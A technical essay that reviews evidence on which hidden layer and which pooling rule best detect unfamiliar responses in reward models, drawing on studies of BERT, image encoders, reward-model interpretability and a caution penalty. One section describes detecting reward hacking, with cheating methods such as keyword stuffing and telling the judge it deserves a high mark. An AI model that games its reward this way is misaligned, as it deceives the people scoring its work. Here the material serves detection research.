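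Cho, Park and colleagues had already found that neither the last layer nor a simple sum over layers was reliably the best choice, in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT on half of the intents in a dataset of user requests and treated the other half as unfamiliar, which is a hard test because the two halves share a style and often a topic. On Banking77, a dataset of banking queries, combining the cosine scores of all layers raised the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.906 compared with a single vector, while combining Mahalanobis distances lowered it from 0.886 to 0.872. On CLINC150, which covers 150 intents, the changes went in the same directions but were smaller.

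Cho and colleagues then trained BERT with a small network connected to all 12 layers. The network compressed each layer's average vector to 64 numbers, and the results were joined into one vector. They used a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of texts with the same intent together and pushes others apart. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 0.949, against 0.921 for ordinary fine-tuning. But another method that used contrastive training on the usual single vector reached 0.938, so over half of the improvement may have little to do with intermediate layers.

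### Image models

Image models offer larger comparisons, and they are less favourable to the middle layers. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ResNet18, a convolutional classifier, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Their novelty score was the energy of a layer,

$$E_\ell = -\log \sum_i e^{a_i},$$

where $a_i$ are the layer's activations. The standard method applies this formula to the logits, the class scores at the output. An oracle that picked the best hidden layer raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.903 on datasets similar to CIFAR-10 and from 0.912 to 0.960 on more distant ones, such as handwritten digits.

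This oracle also had the advantage of choosing the score's direction in each layer. The method relies on unfamiliar images having higher energy than familiar ones, but in some hidden layers they had lower energy, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 therefore counts as 0.8, and no layer can score below 0.5. Guglielmo and Masana also tried three ways of combining all the layers' energies without an oracle, but on average all three did worse than the logits alone. The best, a nearest-neighbour distance between energy profiles, reached 0.851 on the similar datasets and 0.890 on the distant ones.

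Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, provide the strongest counter-evidence. They tested seven families of pretrained image encoders, with ImageNet as the familiar set and photographs of wildlife, places, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar ones. Most models detected unfamiliar images best at the last layer. A few intermediate layers did better in some models, but the gains were small and inconsistent, and early layers generally did badly.

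However, Meza De la Jara and colleagues used a test that put intermediate layers at a greater disadvantage than a distance would. They passed each intermediate layer's vector through the model's existing output head, which had been trained on last-layer vectors, and measured how confident the resulting prediction was. An intermediate layer could represent novelty clearly along directions that this head doesn't use, and a Mahalanobis distance fitted separately at each layer could still detect it.

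Averaging the confidence scores of several layers, always including the last, gave better results. The method chose the layers using only familiar images. It averaged their scores across each candidate combination of layers, sorted the averages into a histogram, and picked the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy. Low entropy means that most scores fall into a few bins, so familiar images get similar scores. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, a model trained to match images to captions, the average AUROC over the four unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.908 to 0.935. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that also passed fell from 42% to 31%.

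The gain varied by dataset and model. On textures, the AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.948, but on SUN, a dataset of scenes, it fell from 0.926 to 0.897. Other models benefited less than CLIP, and results for a standard supervised transformer hardly changed. I doubt that low entropy is a safe criterion by itself. A layer that gave every image the same score would have a histogram with zero entropy but detect nothing. Keeping the last layer in every combination reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

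### Why an earlier layer might win

One common explanation is that training removes whatever its objective doesn't reward. Liu and colleagues use a standard result to make part of this precise. Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no label $Y$ from an input $X$, and suppose training finds the best possible function under the cross-entropy loss, with unlimited data. The output is then

$$f^*(X) = P(Y = 1 \mid X),$$

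and $Y$ is independent of $X$ given $f^*(X)$. Once we know the output, the input tells us nothing more about the label. A model can therefore discard everything else about the input without any increase in its loss. The result needn't hold for a loss with a different optimum. Language models learn to predict the next token rather than to judge answers, so their hidden states can contain evidence about correctness that their output probabilities lack.

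Even a reward model that predicts preferences perfectly can ignore a format that is rare in its training data, as long as the format doesn't affect the judges' preferences. This is a problem for novelty detection, because a detector should flag text in that format.

This argument applies only to the score, though. The final hidden state may still contain the information about format, and if the feature has only shrunk, a Mahalanobis distance can sometimes recover it.

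The argument that layers lose information also can't explain why the middle should be better than the bottom, because the word vectors before the first block contain the whole text. They contain it in a form that a simple distance can't use. A response that recommends a dangerous dose may consist entirely of ordinary medical words, so the average of its word vectors would look normal. Attention has to combine the words before the dangerous claim can have a direction of its own. Last-token pooling fails at the bottom if every response ends with the same end-of-sequence token, because the word vector there is the same for all of them and every distance between them is zero. A good layer therefore has to be late enough to represent meaning, but early enough that training for the output hasn't obscured the unusual parts.

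Skean and colleagues looked for this balance by measuring how compressed each layer is. They put the vectors of a text's tokens into the rows of a matrix $Z$, found the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and computed the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the matrix. In Pythia, it dipped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed fairly high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that Pythia's middle layers filter out noise and keep the meaning. That is nearly the opposite of the explanation that intermediate layers detect unfamiliar text better because they have discarded less.

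I'm not sure the dip shows that any information is missing. Four tokens with orthogonal vectors of length 1 have an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the same vector, of length 10 and orthogonal to all four, is added to each of them, one eigenvalue rises to 401 and the others stay at 1. The entropy falls to about 0.05, but the differences between the tokens don't change. Anisotropy can therefore look like compression. The shared vector would not affect a Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the mean.

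A second explanation is that the last layers specialise in producing the output. Liu and colleagues suggest their result may arise because the last layer concentrates on the next token, leaving less room for a summary of the whole answer. Darrin and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Moving one step further, from the last layer to the logits, lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.71 with Mahalanobis distance and from 0.92 to 0.81 with cosine, but raised it from 0.66 to 0.73 with rank-weighted depth.

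Skean and colleagues tested the role of the training objective by comparing image transformers on ImageNet classification. AIM is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each image patch from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. Its accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, while the accuracy of four non-autoregressive models increased all the way to the last layer. They conclude that autoregressive training causes the mid-depth peak. It can't be the only cause, since BERT isn't autoregressive and its intermediate layers also gave better embeddings than its last. BEiT, an image model trained in a similar way to BERT, did best at its last layer, so something about text or the particular tasks must matter too.

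It is unclear how the specialisation account applies to reward models. Reward training replaces next-token prediction with a preference score, so the last layers may come to specialise in preferences. How far this change extends into earlier layers depends on the training. Other kinds of post-training can also change hidden states. Skean and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, had higher token entropy than the original Qwen 2.5. A layer chosen on a pretrained model may therefore be the wrong one after reward training, and researchers have begun to measure reward models directly.

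The best-supported explanation is that different layers detect different kinds of novelty. In Guglielmo and Masana's experiments, images of new kinds of objects stood out most in the later layers, while blurred or noisy images of familiar objects also stood out in early ones. Early layers of an image model represent edges and textures, which blur and noise change directly. Darrin and colleagues found a similar pattern in text by measuring how much each layer contributed to their isolation forest. In a BERT model trained to recognise emotions in comments, the layers that separated newsgroup posts were different from those that separated sentence pairs from a reasoning dataset. The last layer did not contribute most in either case.

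Different disturbances also affect decoders at different depths. When Skean and colleagues replaced increasing shares of a text's tokens with copies of other tokens from the same text, entropy in Pythia-410M fell mainly in the middle layers. Substituting random tokens from the vocabulary raised it, mainly in the first few layers. Optimising against a reward model often produces repetition, so the middle layers would be a sensible place to look for it. But entropy measures the spread of tokens within one text, so a repetitive response could have low entropy without its pooled vector lying far from the reference set.

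A rule such as "use the layer halfway up" may not transfer from BERT to a decoder. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, tracked the main directions of variation from layer to layer as 31 models processed ordinary benchmark texts. On average, the path of these directions bent most sharply at 56% of the depth in encoder-based embedding models, 89% in decoder-based ones and 78% in base language models.

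They also checked whether each text kept the same nearest neighbours between adjacent layers. They measured this overlap as the number of neighbours shared by both layers divided by the number found in either. In encoders, the overlap was about the same in early and late layers. In the last third of the layers, it was higher than in the first third by 0.144 in decoder-based embedding models and by 0.121 in base language models. So in a decoder, a nearest-neighbour distance may change less between adjacent late layers than between adjacent early ones. This is only an inference, because we can't tell from changes in ordinary texts' neighbours how far away unfamiliar texts will be.

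### Why raw distances don't compare across layers

AUROC depends only on the order of distances within a layer, so engineers can use it to compare layers whose distances are on very different scales. These differences in scale cause problems when engineers use one threshold for every layer, average distances over layers, or look for the layer where a response is "furthest away".

Lengths are the simplest problem. In most current decoders, each block computes its update from a normalised copy of the vector, while the vector itself stays unnormalised. If the updates are roughly at right angles to each other and to the starting vector, their squared lengths add up:

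$$\lVert h(\ell, t) \rVert^2 \approx \lVert h(0, t) \rVert^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \lVert \Delta(j, t) \rVert^2.$$

With updates of length 1 and a negligible starting vector, the hidden state has length 2 after four blocks and about 5.7 after 32. It grows faster if later blocks write larger updates or if the updates point the same way. Euclidean distances tend to grow with it, even if the response is no more unusual at layer 32 than at layer 4. BERT normalises the hidden state itself within every block, which prevents most of this growth, so people used to BERT may not expect it.

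Decoders apply a final normalisation after the last block and before the output head. In Llama models, this step divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Common software returns the last layer's hidden states after this step but the earlier layers' without it. A plot of distance against depth can therefore jump at the last layer for reasons unrelated to novelty.

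The normalisation also removes information about the vector's length. Without its learned constants, it turns both $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ into about $(0.85, 1.13)$. If a response is unusual only because its vector is twice as long as normal, the distance can detect it just before this step but not just after. A fair comparison of layers should compute the last layer's distance both before and after normalisation, or apply the same kind of normalisation to every layer.

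Cosine distance ignores vector length, but it still depends on anisotropy, which varies with depth. In GPT-2, anisotropy is much stronger in the last layer than in the middle layers, so a cosine distance of 0.05 that is unremarkable in a middle layer could be extreme in the last.

Mahalanobis distance copes better. Doubling every vector at a layer multiplies the covariance by four and leaves the distance unchanged. On the vectors used to estimate the mean and covariance, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions at every layer, provided that the covariance is invertible and nothing is added to it. But engineers often do add a small constant to the diagonal, and this brings the units back. Suppose a response lies five standard deviations from the mean along one direction, at two different layers. The familiar variance along that direction is 0.01 at the early layer and 100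 at the late one. Without the constant, the squared distance is 25 at both. With a constant of 1, it is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.01 + 1} \approx 0.25 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{50^2}{100 + 1} \approx 24.8.$$

The same novelty now counts a hundred times more at the late layer. Leaving the constant out is also risky, because a layer with almost no variance in some directions can produce enormous distances for new text and dominate any average over layers. This may be why averaging over layers worked so badly with Mahalanobis distance in Darrin and colleagues' experiments, and why it did less harm with cosine distance, which can't exceed 2.

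The remedy is to express each distance relative to what is normal at its own layer. Jiang and colleagues faced the same problem when building graphs of neighbouring texts, so they set their thresholds as percentiles of each layer's distances. For a reward model, engineers can keep some familiar responses out of the reference set, compute their distances at each layer, and record the percentage of those distances that a new response's distance exceeds at the same layer.

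Here is how much this can matter. Suppose familiar responses have these distances at three layers, independent of each other, and a new response is unusual only at the first:

| | Layer 8 | Layer 20 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mean | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Familiar standard deviation | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| New response | 75 | 210 | 1,100 |
| Standard deviations above the mean | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

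The average of the three raw distances is 462 for the new response and 417 for a typical familiar one. Layer 32 gives this average a standard deviation of about 67 across familiar responses, so the new one is only 0.7 standard deviations above normal and goes undetected. Standardising each layer before averaging puts it about 3.5 standard deviations above normal. Correlation between real layers would change these figures but not the problem. Percentiles would also reveal the unusual value at layer 8, but they stop at 100%, so a new response just beyond the furthest of 1,000 held-out responses gets the same percentile as one ten times further away. Standardised distances preserve that difference, although a few extreme familiar responses can inflate the standard deviation.

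## Layer depth inside reward models

Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of novelty AUROC on a reward model. The evidence on depth comes from language models, text classifiers and image models, so the case for any particular depth is indirect. That case starts with how preference training affects the layers.

### Where the preference gradient enters

In pretraining, the loss acts on the final layer at every token, because each final hidden state has to predict the next token. Reward training acts on it at a single token and along a single direction. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice, so that the loss is $-\log p$. Leaving out the final normalisation, the gradients at the vectors that enter the head are

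$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial h_c(L, T)} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial h_r(L, T)} = (1-p)\,w,$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses. Gradient descent pushes the chosen response's vector along $w$ and the rejected one's the opposite way. The factor $1-p$ is 0.27 for a pair with $p = 0.73$ and 0.01 for a pair with $p = 0.99$, so most of the push comes from pairs that the model still finds hard. The final hidden states of all other tokens get no gradient, since the score doesn't depend on them.

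Earlier layers get their gradient by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial h_c(\ell, t)} = -(1-p)\,J(\ell, t)^\top w, \qquad J(\ell, t) = \frac{\partial h(L, T)}{\partial h(\ell, t)}.$$

At the last token, the residual connections add an identity matrix to $J$, so the gradient $J^\top w$ includes $w$ at every layer. The gradient reaches other tokens only through attention. Its direction varies with the token and the text, which spreads the effect of training on earlier layers over many directions.

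Features that the two responses share cancel out of the score difference, so training has no direct reason to keep or erase them. They may still fade as a side effect, because all features depend on the same weights. Reward training is also short, often a single pass over the data, so the last layer of a reward model probably looks like that of a language model with one direction stretched. This is a guess, though, and how much training damages the shared features could differ a lot between models.

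Developers can limit the damage by regularising the hidden states, for instance by adding a next-token loss to the preference loss. The next-token loss acts on the final layer at many tokens and in many directions, so it favours keeping features that aren't needed to rank the preference pairs. It might also make the final layer better at detecting novelty, but preserving the features needed to write text doesn't guarantee this.

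### Applying the reward head to earlier layers

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured how far up the stack a preference appears. The method takes the last token's hidden state after each layer and applies the final reward head to it:

$$r_\ell(x, y) = w^\top h(\ell, T) + b,$$

where $b$ is the head's constant. Subtracting the rejected response's value from the chosen one's gives a difference for every layer. At an intermediate layer, this is not a difference between two scores that the model would ever output. It is the part of the final difference that already lies along $w$. Nadaf recorded the depth at which it first reached half its final value, as a fraction of the whole stack.

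The study covered two open reward models with 32 layers each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has an ordinary linear head, while ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The response pairs came from the RewardBench benchmark, with 200 pairs for each kind of preference except verbosity, which had 95. The table gives the mean depth and its standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final difference in each model's own units.

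| Kind of preference | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final difference | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half of the difference does not appear until about layer 29, for every kind of preference. Preferences in ArmoRM seem to form earlier and less regularly, which Nadaf attributes to ArmoRM's many objectives. But ArmoRM has no single vector $w$, so the method averages its 19 weight vectors, and the result does not describe the score that ArmoRM outputs.

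ArmoRM's depths also increase with the size of the final difference, without exception. This could easily be an artefact, because when the final difference is close to zero, random variation at an early layer is enough to reach half of it. The claim that correctness forms earliest in ArmoRM deserves little weight because it rests on the smallest difference of the four and the largest spread.

Skywork's figures are steadier, but two features of the method could make its preferences appear to form at later layers than they do. The first is that Nadaf's method doesn't normalise the hidden state at intermediate layers, as the model does before the real head, so vector length affects the measured difference. If both responses' hidden states at layer 16 already point in their final directions but are a quarter as long as at layer 32, the measured difference at layer 16 is only 25% of the final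 one. A head applied after normalisation would give the same difference at both layers. Reassuringly, Nadaf reports that the depths barely change when normalisation is applied at every layer. The accompanying argument, that the method never compares magnitudes across layers, can't be right, because the 50% rule compares them.

The second is direction. Suppose layer 20 records the quality of an answer along some axis $a$ to which the head gives no weight, and layer 29 copies it to $w$. The method would detect no preference until layer 29, yet a classifier trained on layer 20 could separate good answers from bad ones perfectly. A depth of 0.90 is therefore where the preference appears in the form the head uses, and the information may have been in the model much earlier.

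Nadaf's other experiment supports this reading. Both models have 64 sublayers, with one attention sublayer and one feed-forward sublayer per layer. The feed-forward sublayer processes each token on its own. Nadaf computed how much each sublayer's output adds directly to the score difference. Then, for one pair per kind of preference, Nadaf replaced each sublayer's output on the chosen response with its output on the rejected one and measured how far the score moved. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward sublayers made the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but replacing their outputs had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward sublayer's output moved the score by 30.31. Over three pairs, the average rank correlation between direct contribution and effect was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

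A shift of 30 is several times larger than the typical difference between a good answer and a bad one in Skywork, so it probably doesn't measure preference alone. The replacement copies outputs position by position from a text with different words, so the first layer holds a mixture of two responses, and the model may be scoring nonsense. Nadaf's software can flag such cases by computing the Mahalanobis distance of the altered vector from the vectors of ordinary preference data. It uses this novelty detector inside the reward model to check experiments rather than responses.

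In Skywork, the score difference takes its final form only after most of the model's layers. This matters for choosing a layer because a vector from layer 20 differs appreciably from the one that the head uses. These measurements don't show whether the layer-20 vector is better at separating unfamiliar responses from familiar ones.

### How much of a last-layer distance is just the score

A distance computed from the vector that enters the head is never independent of the score. Let $\bar r$ and $s_r$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the reference set. With a linear head, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

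$$D_M(z) \;\ge\; \frac{\big(w^\top (z - \mu)\big)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w} = \left(\frac{r - \bar r}{s_r}\right)^2.$$

A response that scores four standard deviations above or below the average has a squared distance of at least 16, even if it deserves the score.

How much this matters depends on the number of dimensions. For Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, and fixing the score at four standard deviations raises the mean by 15. That increase is nearly one standard deviation of the squared distance in 128 dimensions, but only about a sixth of one in 4,096. So the score along $w$ hardly affects the distance in a full-sized final layer, but in a strongly compressed space a penalty on distance partly penalizes high scores. The bound does not hold at earlier layers, where the score is not a fixed linear function of the vector.

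However, preference may influence far more than the single direction $w$. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared the hidden states of responses in a policy, not a reward model. Pairs with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, and the gap widened with depth. In the deep layers, pairs with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer reward scores. If a reward model behaves the same way, its late layers separate responses partly by quality, and a poor response of a familiar kind could have as large an embedding distance as a good response of an unfamiliar kind. Distances in an earlier layer would mix quality and novelty less, but that layer would also contain less of what the reward model has learned about quality, which is a disadvantage for predicting reward error rather than detecting novelty.

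*Alignment is Localized* (2025) points to the middle layers instead. It used LASSO regression to predict "reward gain", a change in log-probability rather than a reward model's output, from the distance between activations at each of 16 layers. Only the ninth layer had a non-zero coefficient. However, LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. Neighbouring transformer layers are correlated, so the discarded layers may have been almost as informative. The study also used only one pair of models and a small part of its dataset.

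A single centroid may be too crude for any of these layers. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) used a reward model trained from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400,000 preference examples, and measured how far real responses lay from the centroids of several labelled kinds of preference. Some responses were far from every centroid. The paper suggests that the reward model may not rely on any of these kinds of preference when it scores such responses, and that what it relies on instead is uncertain. It would be natural to flag these responses with a warning, but the reward model can still score them correctly.

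### A penalty from the first ten layers

The best evidence that an intermediate layer of a reward model is useful comes from the penalty that Yu and colleagues call caution. They used the OASST reward model, which is based on the DeBERTa encoder. The penalty is the squared error of a second network, the predictor, which here was trained to match the output of the reward model's first ten layers. The predictor learned from at most 5,000 of the chat model's answers to GSM8K training problems and needed no labels. Yu and colleagues standardised the error and the reward on a separate set of responses before combining them.

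The predictor learns the target only where it has examples, so its error should grow on unfamiliar answers. Yu and colleagues make this exact for linear networks. Suppose the response vectors $y$ used in training all lie in a subspace $V$, the target is $W^* y$, and the predictor starts from random weights $W_0$. Gradient descent changes the predictor only along $V$. It ends up equal to $W^*$ inside $V$ and keeps its starting weights outside, so the error on a new vector is

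$$u(y) = \lVert (W_0 - W^*)\, y_\perp \rVert^2,$$

where $y_\perp$ is the part of $y$ outside $V$. With enough random outputs, this is close to a constant times $\lVert y_\perp \rVert^2$. The penalty is thus a distance from the familiar subspace. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it ignores how far a response lies from the mean within that subspace.

The paper also proves that, under strong assumptions, the penalised choice beats the highest-scoring one by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. The proof assumes that true quality depends only on $V$ and that the reward model is exactly right inside $V$ and wrong outside it, which means that every reward error is a novelty error.

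The gain on GSM8K, from 71.5% to 81.1% with 512 samples per problem, required a large weight on the penalty. In a separate set of runs, accuracy was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone. Replacing the target with a randomly initialised network lowered accuracy at every non-zero weight, by about seven points at 0.6. The proof can't explain this gap, because it uses a random target. Something about the trained features must make unusual answers harder to predict.

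Yu and colleagues compared the reward model with a random network, not with the same DeBERTa before preference training, so the result may not be due to that training. Ordinary pretrained features might have done as well.

Their appendix does compare depths, on a smaller test with 100 GSM8K problems and 100 responses to each:

| Layers in target and predictor | Peak accuracy (%) | Accuracy with all samples (%) |
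|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 77 |
| 4 | 81 | 77 |
| 6 | 83 | 78 |
| 8 | 84 | 81 |
| 10 | 84 | 84 |

Accuracy improves with depth, and with ten layers it no longer falls as the number of samples grows. The improvement from two layers to ten is only seven problems out of 100, so the order of neighbouring rows could be luck. The predictor gets deeper along with the target, so either change could be responsible for the improvement. Most importantly, the table stops at layer 10, which is near the top of the base version of DeBERTa-v3 (12 layers) but below the middle of the large version (24 layers). Accuracy is still rising at that depth, so there is no sign that the final layer would be worse and, if anything, there is reason to try deeper layers.

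The predictors with the lowest reconstruction loss did not select better answers. Predictors with the same type of blocks as the reward model had a loss of 0.127 and reached 78.4% to 80.2% accuracy with all samples, while those with plain transformer blocks had losses between 0.242 and 0.281 and reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor also reconstructs unfamiliar responses well. A perfect copy of the first ten layers would have zero error on every input, so it could not detect unfamiliar responses at all. Among the simpler predictors, however, loss and accuracy show no clear relationship, so the finding is mainly a contrast between two architectures. Still, it means that an engineer can't choose a layer by how well the predictor fits it, since a layer might have a low error because it is easy to predict for all text, familiar or not.

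The penalty may also be detecting missing answer lines, which could explain part of its accuracy gain. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, and the correct one had it. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some don't follow the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. An encoder could represent a missing line in its early layers, whereas a subtle error in reasoning might need much more depth.

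### Reward hacking at two-thirds depth

Bad responses can also stand out at an intermediate layer of a modern decoder. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies uncertainty in language models, but in an appendix it tests a detector of reward hacking, here meaning responses that exploit the stated scoring rule instead of doing the task. The language models tested have no reward heads. The data were 100 pairs from School of Reward Hacks, each with a hacked and a genuine response to the same task. They covered 33 ways of cheating, such as stuffing a text with keywords or telling the judge that it deserves a high mark.

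Braun and colleagues took each response's hidden state at the token that ends the turn, two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. They averaged the difference in hidden states between hacked and genuine responses over 70 pairs and looked for the words whose directions best matched it. These included "joke", "funny" and "fake" for Magistral, and "bizarre" and "absurd" for Gemma. They then built a new direction from the top 15 words, contrasted with common English words, and scored responses by their position along it.

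| Model | Layer | AUROC, 30 unseen pairs | AUROC, unseen ways of cheating | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 of 60 | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 of 64 | 0.926 | 0.969 | 0.607 |
| Magistral Small | 27 of 40 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.593 |

To test unseen ways of cheating, Braun and colleagues left out one method at a time and rebuilt the direction from the others. The scores were high, and length explains little of them. This is the more impressive result because optimisation against a reward model tends to find exploits that nobody has labelled.

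The detector depends on labelled hacked responses, though, and it misses cheating that looks normal. Plausible invented citations and excessive politeness were among the hardest to detect, while absurd text was the easiest. Braun and colleagues conclude that the direction does not capture an intention to cheat. A distance detector would probably have the same weakness, since a fabricated citation in a well-written answer would likely change the embedding very little.

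The paper reports reward hacking results at only one depth, two-thirds of the way through the model. Fixing this depth in advance avoided the bias of picking the best layer afterwards, but it leaves open whether the last layer would have done as well. For uncertainty, the paper does vary the depth, and the part of its score that comes from hidden states did best in the middle to late layers.

Their way of finding word directions would also help with reward models. To read an intermediate layer, they don't apply the output weights to it directly. They first estimate the average Jacobian $\bar J_\ell$, which describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, and use it to translate each word's output direction into a direction at that layer. The same step would turn the reward head into

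$$w_\ell = \bar J_\ell^\top w,$$

which is the average direction along which the preference gradient reaches layer $\ell$. If layer 20 stores quality along an axis that a later layer copies to $w$, this direction would include that axis, while Nadaf's method would miss it. An engineer could then split a distance at layer 20 into the part that affects the score and the part that doesn't, and test which of them predicts reward error.

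## Last-token, mean and attention pooling

After choosing layer 20, an engineer still has 300 hidden states for a 300-token response, and most distances need just one vector. Last-token, mean and attention pooling all produce it as a weighted sum:

$$z = \sum_{t \in S} \alpha_t\, h(\ell, t), \qquad \sum_{t \in S} \alpha_t = 1,$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens included and $\alpha_t \ge 0$ is the weight of token $t$. The rules differ only in their weights:

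| Rule | Weight of token $t$ |
|---|---|
| Last-token pooling | 1 for the last token $T$, 0 for all others |
| Mean pooling | $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in $S$ |
| Attention pooling | $e^{s_t} / \sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}$, where $s_t$ is some score for token $t$ |

Suppose three tokens have the vectors $(2, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(4, 2)$. Last-token pooling gives $(4, 2)$ and mean pooling gives $(2, 2)$. Attention pooling with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 gives $(1, 3.2)$. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension, gives $(4, 4)$. No attention weights could produce that vector, because it takes one coordinate from the second token and the other from the third.

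### What each vector records

In a causal model, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole response, but it doesn't necessarily retain all of the response's content. It has the same $d$ dimensions as any other hidden state, and the training losses only require it to help predict the next token (often just an end marker after a finished answer) and later the score, although it may also retain other content.

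Mean pooling keeps more local detail. Residual connections carry information about each token through the layers at that token's own position, so the average includes some information about every token and its context. But averaging also dilutes local changes. If garbling ten tokens in a 300-token response shifts each of their hidden states by the same vector and leaves the others unchanged, the mean shifts by one thirtieth of that vector.

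Dilution also depends on where the strange content is. Changing token $k$ can't affect the hidden states before it, so the mean changes by

$$\Delta z = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=k}^{n} \Delta h(\ell, t).$$

In a 300-token response, a bizarre opening sentence can alter all 300 terms of the mean, but a false conclusion in the last 15 tokens can alter only 15, so the last token is a better place to look for the false conclusion. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026; not the group behind InfoRM) start from this contrast to build a reward model that combines all three kinds of pooling. They argue that last-token pooling suits evidence at the end of a response, such as a wrong final answer, while mean pooling suits qualities spread over the whole text, such as coherence.

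### Where attention weights come from

"Attention pooling" covers two quite different methods. In learned attention pooling, a small extra component scores each token, usually by

$$s_t = q^\top h(\ell, t),$$

where $q$ is a vector learned in training. Some versions add a constant to every score, but the constant cancels out of the weights.

A pooler trained on preferences has no reason to keep novelty. Let $r = w^\top z$ be the score from a linear head. With the hidden states held fixed, differentiating with respect to one token's attention score gives

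$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t\, w^\top \big(h(\ell, t) - z\big).$$

In a chosen response, training raises the weight of tokens whose component along $w$ is above the pooled vector's, and lowers the weight of tokens whose component is below it. In a rejected response, it does the opposite. If a strange passage has the same component along $w$ as the rest of the response, the gradient that would change its weight is zero, however unusual the passage is in every other direction. Its weight then depends on what $q$ learned from other texts.

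The effect can be large, and the preference data does not determine whether it helps or hurts detection. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens have an attention score of 0 and one strange token has a score of −5. The strange token's weight is 0.00007, about 150 times smaller than under mean pooling, and a distance computed from $z$ will almost certainly fail to detect it. With a score of +5, its weight would be 0.60, and the detector would work very well.

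The alternative is to reuse the attention that the model computes anyway. In each layer, every attention head assigns weights from the last token to itself and all earlier tokens. (These heads are parts of the transformer block and have nothing to do with the reward head.) Averaging over the $H$ heads gives

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} A_i(T, t),$$

where $A_i(T, t)$ is the weight that head $i$ gives to token $t$ when updating the last token. This needs no training, so it can't overfit the preference data by itself. But the weights show which tokens the block used for its update, and an odd token may be of no use for that.

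Using the model's attention weights for pooling also causes practical problems. Many decoders give much of their attention to the first token, which carries almost no content, so an engineer usually has to leave that token out and rescale the other weights. The model also applies these weights to transformed copies of the hidden states, whereas pooling applies them to the hidden states themselves. A token with a large weight but a tiny transformed copy therefore contributes little to the model's computation but could dominate the pooled vector. Fast attention software tends not to return the weights, and switching to slower software makes the method less appealing.

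### Pooling the whole text or only the response

For last-token pooling, the set $S$ hardly matters as long as it includes the last token. For an average it matters a great deal. Let the prompt have $n_x$ tokens with mean $z_x$, and the response $n_y$ tokens with mean $z_y$. The mean of the whole text is

$$z_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_x}{n_x + n_y}\, z_x + \frac{n_y}{n_x + n_y}\, z_y.$$

With a 900-token prompt and a 100-token response, the response contributes only a tenth of the vector.

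This does little harm when a linear head compares equally long responses to the same prompt. The prompt's hidden states can't depend on the response that follows, so $z_x$ is the same for both responses and cancels. The remaining difference is ten times smaller, and the head can make up for that with larger weights.

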